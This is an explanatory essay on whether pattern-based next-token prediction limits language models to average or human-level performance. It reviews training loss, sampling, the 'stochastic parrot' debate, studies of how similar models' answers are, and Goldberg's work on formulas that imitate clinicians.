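# Can Pattern-Based Prediction Reach Expert Level? Novelty, Expertise and the Meaning of "Just Pattern Matching"

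## What do people mean by "just pattern matching"?

Developers build a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by adjusting the billions of numbers in a neural network until it is good at continuing text that people wrote. Because the training starts from human writing, some people conclude that the model can only match patterns in that writing, and so can never do better than the writers. Whether that follows depends on what "pattern matching" means, and people use the phrase for at least four things.

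### How developers train a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives two examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as three tokens, "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 received the number 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which partly explains why models have struggled with long arithmetic.

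The network then learns by next-token prediction. It receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up which token really came next and changes the network's numbers slightly, so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats the step billions of times. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of N tokens is

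L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all N positions. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token with probability one half has a loss of 1 bit, a token with probability one eighth has a loss of 3 bits, and a token with probability 1 has a loss of zero.

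Suppose that in the training text, the words "The cat is on the" are followed by "mat" half of the time, "floor" a quarter of the time, and "table" and "roof" an eighth of the time each. A model with exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.75 bits. A second model gives "mat" 97% and the other three words 1% each. Its loss is almost zero when "mat" comes next but 6.6 bits when another word does, for an average of about 3.3 bits. Both models rank "mat" first, yet the second has nearly twice the loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, and *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) describes this whole stage of training as a fit to such frequencies.

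Nothing in the formula refers to truth or quality, and grammar affects the probability only indirectly. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report that GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more likely because its words are more common. But when two sentences differ only in the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is", GPT-2 nearly always gives the correct form the higher probability, which suggests that it did learn some grammar. Many influences affect a single probability, and separating them takes a careful comparison.

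The program writes by drawing one token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Before each draw, it adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature (T), raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. At temperature 1, "mat" follows "The cat is on the" half of the time. At 0.5, its share rises to about 73% and that of "table" drops from 12.5% to under 5%. Near 0, the program writes "mat" almost every time.

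A model at this stage is a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, which continued the sentence with an invented political biography and gave no name. Developers therefore add post-training. They fine-tune the model on chosen examples of instructions and good responses, which changes the data but not the loss, as the blog post *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* points out. Reinforcement learning changes more than the data. The model produces its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In one common version, people rank several responses, a second model learns to imitate the rankings, and its scores serve as the reward. In other versions, the reward comes from an automatic check,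 such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. There is then no human-written next token to compare with, and an answer that nobody would have written can still get the highest score. The argument that a model cannot beat human text because it imitates human text therefore applies more directly to base models than to the products most people use.

### Four meanings of the phrase

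In its narrowest sense, pattern matching means retrieving stored text. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine nicknamed Blockhead that stores a prepared answer to anything a judge might ask and looks it up. Most philosophers agree that such a machine would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner take as their null hypothesis that language models work like Blockhead, and ask whether the evidence refutes it. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of items even when the labels are random and there is no rule to learn.

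Other people mean surface word statistics. The classic example is the n-gram model, which counts how often each word has followed the few words before it and uses those counts to continue the text. Borchmann notes that such a model treats "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" as unrelated because they share no words.

Matching can also work by substitution. If "pens" and "apples" have led to the same continuations in many training examples, a system can treat them as interchangeable and answer a question about apples with what it learned from pens. Chang and colleagues give this kind of matching an exact mathematical definition. Such a system can handle new combinations, but only when the pieces it swaps behaved alike in training.

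In the broadest sense, a pattern is any regularity a network has learned, even one as abstract as a rule of grammar or a method of long division. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, use the phrase in roughly this way. They describe language as patterns ranging from fixed idioms ("kick the bucket") through templates with a slot ("to jog ___ memory") to bare sentence structures. They replaced most of the content words in a same-day sports article with nonsense and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate it. The model turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which was almost exactly the original. It got the team names wrong, but the names it gave were those of real American football teams. Since no count of word sequences contains "dwoiseed", the meaning had to come from the word order,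 the endings, the numbers and general knowledge of football.

A school question shows how much the four senses differ. Pens cost 3 dollars each. Mia buys 4 and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? Suppose the training text contains this question and its answer, 8 dollars.

| Meaning of "pattern matching" | The same question in new words (correct answer: 8) | 17 pens at 23 dollars each, paid with 500 dollars (correct answer: 109) |
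|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored text | Failure if the match must be exact; 8 if the nearest stored question will do | 8, or some other stored answer |
| Surface word statistics | Depends on how common the new wording is | A plausible sum of money, right only by luck |
| Substituting fragments | 8, if training showed that the old and new phrases behave alike | 109 only if training covered the pieces, such as 17 × 23 = 391 |
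| Any learned regularity | 8, if the model learned the right regularity | 109, if the model learned to multiply and subtract |

Changing the numbers in a problem is a stronger test than rewording it, because a loose form of retrieval can still handle rewording. The bottom row differs from the others because every entry in it is conditional. One network may have learned what buying and paying involve. Another may have learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the product from the third, which fails if the shop gives away every fourth pen. Both networks match patterns in the broad sense, so the phrase "pattern matching" doesn't help predict which of them will fail.

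Like language models, people can fail when a familiar question is slightly altered. Researchers often treat such a failure as a sign of "mere" pattern matching, which assumes that people do not fail in the same way. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday questions to 142 people and 46 models. Both groups did well when asked what happens to soup on a stove when somebody turns the stove on (it gets warmer), but often went wrong when the soup was on a table instead. People averaged 71% correct, below two of the strongest models tested, DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%. The researchers concede that some questions are ambiguous, but inattention does not seem to explain the human errors, because a second group of participants tended to repeat their errors when asked the same question again. A brittle answer may still show that a system relies on familiar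 content, but not that it works in a way that human reasoning never does.

### Who uses the phrase, and who objects

The best-known version of the criticism is "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. They argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. The model therefore has no access to the meanings, and readers who find its text coherent are supplying the coherence themselves. In an interview for Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Emily Bender tied the metaphor to pattern recognition, saying that the technology learns patterns from its data and reproduces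 them in use.

The paper predates ChatGPT, and much of it concerns bias, poorly documented data and misplaced trust. It also grants that a model might manipulate linguistic form well enough to pass tests of understanding, which it calls cheating. Someone could therefore accept its whole argument about meaning and still expect a model to outscore specialists on tests.

Later critics raise different objections. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) suggests that apparent reasoning may be retrieval of training responses by their surface features. It cites findings that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and that minor format changes can drastically alter accuracy. This objection does concern performance, because it implies that models will fail on unfamiliar questions. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human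 intelligence* (2026), is more concerned with models' lack of contact with the world. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached similar verdicts to the people, but their justifications drew on patterns of language, while people referred to facts and past events. "Where a human judges, a model correlates," he writes. The experiment is suggestive, but a written justification is weak evidence of how either a person or a model reached a verdict.

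In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether surface statistics alone explain how language models work. They described invented languages to five models in plain English, gave no examples of the desired output, and chose rules that conflict with ordinary word patterns. A system that relied only on surface statistics should have drifted back to ordinary English. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instruction, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The base model among the five also moved in the right direction, though less strongly. The researchers present this as proof that some abstraction exists, but do not claim humanlike understanding. Their result is strong evidence against surface statistics as a full explanation, but it does not establish how far the abstraction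 extends.

Piper calls the popular form of the criticism "highbrow misinformation", by which she means statements that are seldom strictly false but leave readers with a false picture. She is responding to a 2025 article in The Atlantic by Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that models make statistically informed guesses about the next word. She says this describes a base model, which post-training turns into one that follows instructions. As an example of what current systems can do, she describes how Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was modifying a video game for her while she worked on the essay. When the game crashed, Claude Code found her screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it. She also argues that a model that could only produce the likeliest text should be unable to write deliberately unlikely text on request, which current models can do.

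One of her readers replied that every model at every stage is still a next-token predictor, that fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all of the information comes from the base model. This is a largely fair description of the machinery, since a post-trained model still outputs a probability for each possible next token. But "next-token predictor" describes the form of the output, and a model can produce either a correct proof or nonsense one token at a time.

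The problem is mostly the word "just", which adds claims such as that the model only memorises, that it has learned no general methods, or that it must fail on unfamiliar input. Each of these may be true of a given model on a given task, but each needs its own evidence. Millière and Buckner call inferring such limits from the description alone the "Redescription Fallacy". Describing a piano as a set of hammers that strike strings doesn't show that it can't produce harmony, and describing brain activity as neural firings doesn't show that brains can't think. Scott Alexander develops the brain comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. To establish a limit, a critic has to show that a system of that kind can't do the task. This is possible if "pattern matching" means retrieval or surface statistics, because both imply particular failures, but not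 if it includes patterns at any level of abstraction. In that broad sense the phrase rules out nothing, including expert performance, because, as Zimmerman and colleagues remark, essentially everything in their experiments would then be pattern matching, including the successes.

### Exceeding the sources, and reaching expert level

The claim that a model cannot exceed its training data also combines two separate claims. Suppose a developer trains a model on a large set of scans labeled by a hundred radiologists. The model might read the next ordinary scan more accurately than any of them. On this familiar input, it would show transcendence, which means scoring higher than the best individual source. Being right about a disease that none of the radiologists ever met is a different achievement. A scan showing it would be out of distribution with respect to disease, even if the scanner and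 image format were the usual ones. Success at either task is poor evidence of success at the other, and arguments about the limits of imitation often confuse the two.

New wording is a much lower standard than either. GPT-2's sentence about the president in 1880 was probably new, but it was useless.

"Expert level" is also ambiguous. It can mean the average working professional, the best individual in the field, or the best group, such as a panel of specialists with time to check one another's work. Published comparisons use different standards. Millière and Buckner cite results that put GPT-4 between the 80th and 99th percentiles of applicants on graduate admissions tests, and a separate claim that it programs about as well as the average software engineer. Neither shows how GPT-4 compares with the best individual or the best group in a field.

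A supposed ceiling would also mean different things depending on whether the average or the best of a model's sources sets it. Non-specialists write most of the text on most subjects, so a model limited to the average of its sources could fall well short of an ordinary professional. A model limited to the best of its sources would be as competent as the best available writer in every subject at once, which no single expert is, though it would not surpass any of those writers in their own subjects.

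## Does predicting typical text produce average answers?

Critics of language models more often argue for the lower of these ceilings, the average. Training rewards a model for predicting what people usually write, which on most subjects is ordinary, so it seems the model's answers will be ordinary too.

### The argument from the average

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a version of the argument in a 2024 New Yorker essay, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art". *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either*, a reply to the essay, summarises part of his case as the claim that AI output must be unoriginal because AI mimics what is already online. The reply points out that Chiang's own essay resembled arguments already in circulation.

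Chiang also objects that people who use generative AI make too few of the choices that art requires. In Andrew Erickson's interview with him, *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), he describes art as a concentrated form of intention and objects that generative AI turns small inputs into big outputs. Someone who uses a twenty-word prompt to request a novel has made very few of the choices a novel requires, and the program has to make the rest. This objection would apply even if the program wrote better than any novelist. Chiang asks his listeners to imagine a machine that produces a profoundly moving picture at every press of a button, and argues that people would still come to treat the pictures as disposable. Only the claim about originality bears on how good a model's work can be.

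*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) makes the case in more detail. Its subject is business strategy, but the argument applies to any field. During training, a model learns frequent patterns quickly and weights them heavily. When it writes, it therefore assigns most of the probability to a small set of familiar continuations, and the sampling software rarely picks anything else. McBride concludes that a model articulates the "center of gravity" of its training data on the prompt's subject, and almost never produces rare ideas, including the ones that lead to discoveries. He concedes that models do not output "the simple mean" of their data and that he uses "mean" loosely.

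As evidence, McBride cites a 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues. Models gave the right birthday for famous people 99% of the time, but for rarely mentioned people only about 23% of the time. They could decode a message by shifting each letter 13 places, which is a common puzzle cipher, but failed with shifts of 2 or 8 places, although the rule is equally simple. McBride then arranges tasks by how far they lie from the recombination of familiar text:

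| Tasks, from easiest to hardest | McBride's assessment |
|---|---|
| Finding and combining documented information, stating the consensus, imitating a format or style | Models excel |
| Drawing analogies, recombining familiar ideas, routine calculation | Mostly within their competence |
| Explaining a puzzling observation, strict deduction, causal reasoning, new ideas that contradict an accepted belief | Far behind people |
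| Decisions under deep uncertainty, long-range planning, new ideas that contradict many accepted beliefs | Poor, and for such ideas hopeless |

McBride's main example for the bottom row is the first iPhone. In 2007, the industry expected a good phone to have a keyboard or stylus, a removable battery, a cut-down operating system, a plastic screen and a 3G connection. Apple went against all five expectations. McBride argues that a model trained on everything written by 2006 would have proposed something like an improved BlackBerry, and that one trained on the physics of 1905 could not have produced special relativity. He did not train such models, so the examples illustrate his argument but don't test it. His benchmark scores for the third row come from models of 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to newer ones.

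McBride writes that models with the current architecture will "never" make scientific or strategic breakthroughs. To support a conclusion that strong, he has to show that training or sampling rules out breakthroughs, not only that familiar output is more common.

### Why a distribution is not an average

Some kinds of training do produce averages. Suppose half the documents in a set give a bridge's length as 100 metres and half give it as 200. If a program must output a single number and is trained to minimize the squared difference between that number and the one in each document, its best answer is 150, which appears in none of the documents.

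The loss for a language model works differently. For a context c, let p(x | c) be the frequency with which token x comes next in the training data, and let q(x | c) be the model's probability for it. The expected loss is

−Σ p(x | c) log₂ q(x | c) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first term on the right, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match for every continuation, including rare ones. In the bridge example, a model gets the lowest loss by assigning a probability of one half to 100, one half to 200 and zero to 150.

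The sampling settings then determine how much of the distribution reaches the user. McBride supposes that 90% of the training data name Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet* and 10% name Christopher Marlowe, and says that a model will almost always answer "Shakespeare". But the training loss favors a model that learns these frequencies, and at temperature 1 such a model would answer "Marlowe" one time in ten. At 0.5, it would answer "Marlowe" about one time in 80. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share and discards the rest. With the share set at 90%, the model would never answer "Marlowe".

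Low temperature favours the most common option, which statisticians call the mode, rather than an average. Over a long text, choosing the most probable option at every step can produce something quite untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical series has about 60 heads.

A model can also produce rare ideas if it is sampled enough times. If an idea has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, it has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 independent attempts. Somebody still has to recognise it among the 300 results, which may be harder than generating it.

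The meaning of "frequency" is also unclear for anything longer than a phrase. Nearly every paragraph a model writes appears nowhere in its training data. McBride himself describes a model producing the phrase "an orange-slice sandwich" from familiar parts. The model must get its probabilities from patterns that the new text shares with old text, and those patterns can be very abstract. The claim that models favour frequent patterns therefore doesn't settle which whole ideas they can reach.

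### How context can reverse the odds

The most important part of p(x | c) is the context, c. One common falsehood McBride cites is that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand. Suppose 70% of the texts that address this question are wrong and 30% are right. With no other context, the best prediction gives the wrong answer a probability of 70%, and at a temperature near 0 the model would give that answer every time.

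Now suppose that zoologists wrote 20% of these texts and were right 90% of the time, while everybody else was right 15% of the time, so that 30% of all the texts are still right. If the preceding text makes clear that the author is a zoologist, the best prediction gives the right answer a probability of 90%, even though only 30% of the texts contain it.

A much weaker clue can be enough. Suppose 80% of the zoologists' texts have a technical style, compared with 5% of the others. Technical texts by zoologists are then 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of the total, and those by other people are 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%, so a technical text has an 80% chance of being by a zoologist. If style makes no difference to how often each group gives the right answer, the probability of the right answer after a technical opening is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 75%.

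| What the context reveals | Probability of the right answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the author | 30% | 0.88 bits |
| The style | 75% if technical, 19% if not | 0.72 bits |
| Whether the author is a zoologist | 90% if so, 15% if not | 0.58 bits |

The last column shows why training encourages a model to use such clues. A model that uses style has a lower loss than one that ignores it, even though nobody has labeled the experts or the true answer. Different kinds of authors write different things, so the average of all authors is a bad prediction in most contexts, and a good predictor of mixed text has to learn how they differ.

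The example does not show how to find the right context. Someone who asks about ostriches in everyday words gives the model the context of everyday writing. Post-training can make careful answers the default, but perhaps nobody knows what kind of text would contain the solution to an unsolved problem. McBride raises this difficulty with simply telling a model to reject an accepted theory, since the user would have to know which theory to reject and in what way. Technical style is also easy to fake, so if a prompt reads like the work of a confident crank with a good technical vocabulary, the best prediction of what comes next may be the crank's conclusion.

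Context also fails to correct an error that the experts share. If 95% of zoologists believed the ostrich story, signs of expertise would make the wrong answer more likely. Around 1900, most physicists assumed that light travels through an ether, so a prompt in the style of a leading physicist would have made a model more likely to assume it too. Describing an author can't lead a model to select a theory that nobody has written down. The model would have to produce it by combining what it has learned in a new way, which minimising the loss neither guarantees nor rules out.

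### Can prediction require more skill than writing?

A more ambitious reply to the argument from the average is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. Imagine a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer chose 83 and 97, multiplied them and wrote down 8,051. To predict the numbers that come after 8,051, a model has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them. An ordinary computer can easily choose and multiply primes of several hundred digits, but it has no known practical way to factor the product.

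Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Researchers write down the result they observed, but a model predicting their paper has to anticipate the result from the description of the experiment. A novelist may spend an hour on a sentence, while a model has only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make may take more knowledge than making it. A model that already predicted text better than any human could still lower its loss, so the training objective doesn't limit the model to human level.

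But training does not necessarily achieve a difficult objective. A model that could foresee coin tosses would also have a lower loss, but no amount of training on fair tosses will produce one. Factoring large numbers might be possible in principle, but it would hardly affect the loss. Suppose that a training set of ten trillion tokens contains a million lines that each end in a 100-digit prime factor. If the model has to guess, each of these numbers adds roughly 330 bits to the total loss, so perfect factoring would reduce the average loss by only about 0.00003 bits per token. Training time and network size are limited, and almost any other improvement would reduce the loss more.

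A model might learn to forecast an election by learning how elections work, or by learning the steps that human analysts write down when they forecast one. In the second case, its skill comes from predicting what analysts would write, and it may fail where their methods fail. One way to investigate is to ask a model for a forecast with no explanation, and then for an analyst's written reasoning followed by a forecast. If the second forecast is much better, some of the model's ability depends on reproducing human reasoning steps. The model could still do better than any one analyst, because it can apply the steps more consistently and to more information.

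Finally, a predictor may have skill that its output does not show. A perfect predictor of a chess grandmaster's moves would reproduce the grandmaster's blunders, even if it could find better moves, because predicting those would raise its loss. The argument removes one supposed reason why models must stop at human level, but whether they surpass it has to be tested.

### Do models predict text better than people?

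The best language models are better than people at the narrow task of predicting the next word. People also predict words as they read, and they read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare reading times with the probabilities that models assign. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews these comparisons. Among earlier models, the ones that predicted text more accurately also matched human reading times more closely. In studies from about 2022 onwards, the relationship reversed. The best models now assign high probabilities to words that still slow readers down.

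Oh and Linzen attribute the difference to two kinds of memory. One is memory of the training data. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Many readers cannot complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a model that has retained the fact will give "Tupelo" a high probability. The other is memory of the current text. When a long passage appears twice, models give the words probabilities close to 1 the second time, while people predict them less accurately. Readers also struggle to find the subject of "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and estimates based on models' probabilities are too low for how much this slows reading.

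Most of this evidence is indirect, because it measures reading times instead of having people and the model guess the same words. It also comes mainly from ordinary readers, but Oh and Linzen describe a similar pattern among readers with specialist knowledge. Training a model on some biology and physics textbooks made its predictions fit these readers' behaviour better, but training it on too much of this material made the fit worse. They suggest the fit worsened because the model had acquired more factual expertise than the readers.

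A system that had only learned what a typical person expects would not predict better than a typical person, so these results count against the simplest version of the argument from the average. But they come mostly from breadth of knowledge and from memory, and do not show that a model understands biology better than a biologist.

### How similar are models' answers to one another?

A model can learn a wide distribution and still give everyone much the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, reporting detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, at temperature 1 and with top-p sampling at 90%. A separate program converted every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Jiang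 and colleagues then measured how close two embeddings, u and v, were by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case.

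In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They report that the answers formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the request with 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. The remaining answers contained many rarer images, including glaciers, candles and calligraphers.

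Schaeffer and colleagues summarise such a distribution by its effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of idea i. Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. The effective number was 6.2 for all the time metaphors, but only 1.9 when they counted just the answers that committed to a single metaphor. Most of the variety came from answers that listed options, and these came largely from five of the models.

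These results correct the claim that there are two clusters, but the river still appears in four out of five answers. In data that Jiang and colleagues shared with Schaeffer and colleagues, its share was even higher, at 90.2%. However, time was an unusually uniform topic. Schaeffer's team tested 11 others, including love, travel and food, and most produced more varied answers.

They also question the scale that Jiang and colleagues used. Two answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and often a format even when their ideas differ, so a similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks next to the roughly 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so repeated ideas explain only part of the measured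 similarity.

Neither study asked people the same questions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares about 90 human answers with 34,500 answers from 23 models in each language. People's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 65.7 out of 100. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 scored higher. The other eight all included one of two very small models whose output breaks down outside English. In every language and on every measure of similarity, the models' answers were more similar to each other than people's answers were.

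The human sample is much smaller, and a shared style could make models' answers look alike even when the ideas differ. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' answers to standard creativity tests were substantially more alike than people's, even after controlling for the answers' structure. This makes it less likely that form alone explains the difference. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that models' answers vary less than people's, although the size of the difference depends on the task and the measure.

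### Low variety is not average quality

None of these similarity scores measures how good the answers are, since similar answers can all be excellent and varied ones can all be bad. When a question has one correct answer, such as whether ostriches bury their heads, variety means that some of the answers are wrong.

Similar answers become a problem when someone needs many different attempts. Suppose each idea for a new product has a 10% chance of success. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, with 50 independent ideas, but only 10% with 50 versions of the same idea, even though the average quality is the same.

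This supports a narrower version of McBride's case. He warns of herding, in which every firm in an industry receives the same advice, so none gains an advantage even if the advice is sound. He also cites a 2022 study by Blohm and colleagues in which machine learning algorithms matched or outperformed individual investors on average when judging start-ups, but missed the extreme winners. Those algorithms were not language models, but the result shows that a system can beat people on average and still be poor at finding exceptional cases.

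Researchers also disagree about whether users can recover the missing variety. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a method intended to increase diversity, with the temperature raised to 2. They found that 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, and concluded that developers also need to train models differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p sampling does not increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence that other methods would fail. In their own tests, changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The ostrich example would lead us to expect this, because the less common answers are already in the distribution and a different context makes them more probable.

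### Does the sameness come from post-training?

Many researchers blame post-training for the lack of variety, and there is some reason to suspect it. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer in a large set, and the judges often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. In these cases, the models that developers use to score answers during reinforcement learning matched human ratings less well. Training on such scores can push a model towards one taste even where people's tastes differ.

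Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, examined when the sameness appears during training. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four open models in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families, repeating this after every stage of post-training. After the first stage, fine-tuning, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests. The later stages, which used people's preferences and automatic checks as feedback, raised it only a little, so most of the sameness in these models was present before reinforcement learning began.

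Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates the sameness or reveals it. They trained a base model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they later tested, or used the images that the model later favoured for them. The fine-tuned model still favoured a particular image for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, four of the five topics. It had learned only the format from the examples, so the preferences must have come from elsewhere, most likely the original next-token training.

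They then added a single metaphor for each topic to the fine-tuning data. When it was the metaphor the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it was the sixth most common, it appeared in only 1% to 12%. A single, deliberately odd metaphor about food had no effect. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The model began to reproduce an odd metaphor only after the data included five to seven copies of it.

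Fine-tuning can therefore make a model favour a new answer if the data are repetitive enough, but it strengthens an existing preference much more easily. The experiment tested one fairly small model on one kind of creative task, and a sandwich is a particularly unlikely metaphor for time. Still, Fortier and colleagues found that base models also converge on preferred answers under certain prompts. One possible explanation is that the format of a helpful assistant's reply acts as a context that selects a narrow part of what the base model has learned.

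If so, post-training accounts for much of the sameness that users see, but not for the models' underlying preferences for particular answers. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the training text could not by itself predict which answers the models would converge on, whereas McBride's account would suggest that it could.

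## Can a model outperform everyone it learned from?

Favouring the most common answer makes a model's output less varied but can also make it more accurate. If people tend to agree when they are right and make different mistakes when they are wrong, the most common answer can be right more often than any one person. Psychologists studied a related effect long before language models by comparing professionals with simple formulas.

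### Formulas against professionals

The psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to the comparison with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and a formula predicted the same thing, such as whether a patient would recover. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes some of the early studies. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of first-year college students after interviewing them and reading their test scores and personal records. An equation with two variables, an aptitude score and high school grades, did about as well for women and better for men. In a 1941 study, a scale that added up 30 ratings of each patient correctly predicted 90% of the remissions after electroshock therapy, while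 the hospital's psychiatrists predicted 52%.

After a statistical error in one study was corrected, the formula did at least as well as the professionals in all of Meehl's studies. Grove and Meehl later tallied 136 studies, counting a win only when the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won 64, the professionals won 8, and the other 64 were roughly equal. In most of the studies, the professionals had more information than the formula. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

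However, researchers often chose the weights in these formulas by fitting them to what had happened to earlier patients or students, and most of the formulas didn't imitate anyone. A base model learns from what people wrote, including their mistakes, so a closer precedent would be a formula that learned only from the professionals' own judgments.

### Formulas that imitate professionals

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested such formulas on judgments that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had looked at the personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients, which consisted of 11 scores per patient, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula of the form

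predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

Here the x's are a patient's scores, and the b's are weights chosen to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. Goldberg did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to choose the weights. He then measured how well the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions each correlated with those diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

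Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The typical formula's correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

The formulas won because they were consistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on different days, but a formula always gives it the same rating. The cost is that a simple weighted sum leaves out some sound judgments, for example when a psychologist correctly sees that two high scores mean more together than separately. Goldberg derived an equation for the difference in accuracy between formula and psychologist:

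difference = G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) − C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the formula fitted to them, and Rₑ measures how closely the diagnoses follow the best possible weighted sum. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and C is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and diagnoses that the formulas leave unexplained. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Consistency therefore added about 0.07 to the correlation, and losing the judgments that the fitted formula doesn't capture subtracted about 0.05.

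Whether this counts as transcendence depends on who the sources are. A formula that learned from one psychologist and outperformed that psychologist surpassed its only source. But a language model learns from many people, so a fairer comparison would pool all 29 psychologists and compare the result with the best one, who scored 0.39. The average of all 29 ratings scored 0.35 and a formula fitted to that average scored 0.33, both better than the typical psychologist but worse than the best. The most accurate formula based on a single psychologist scored 0.43, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify it without knowing the diagnoses.

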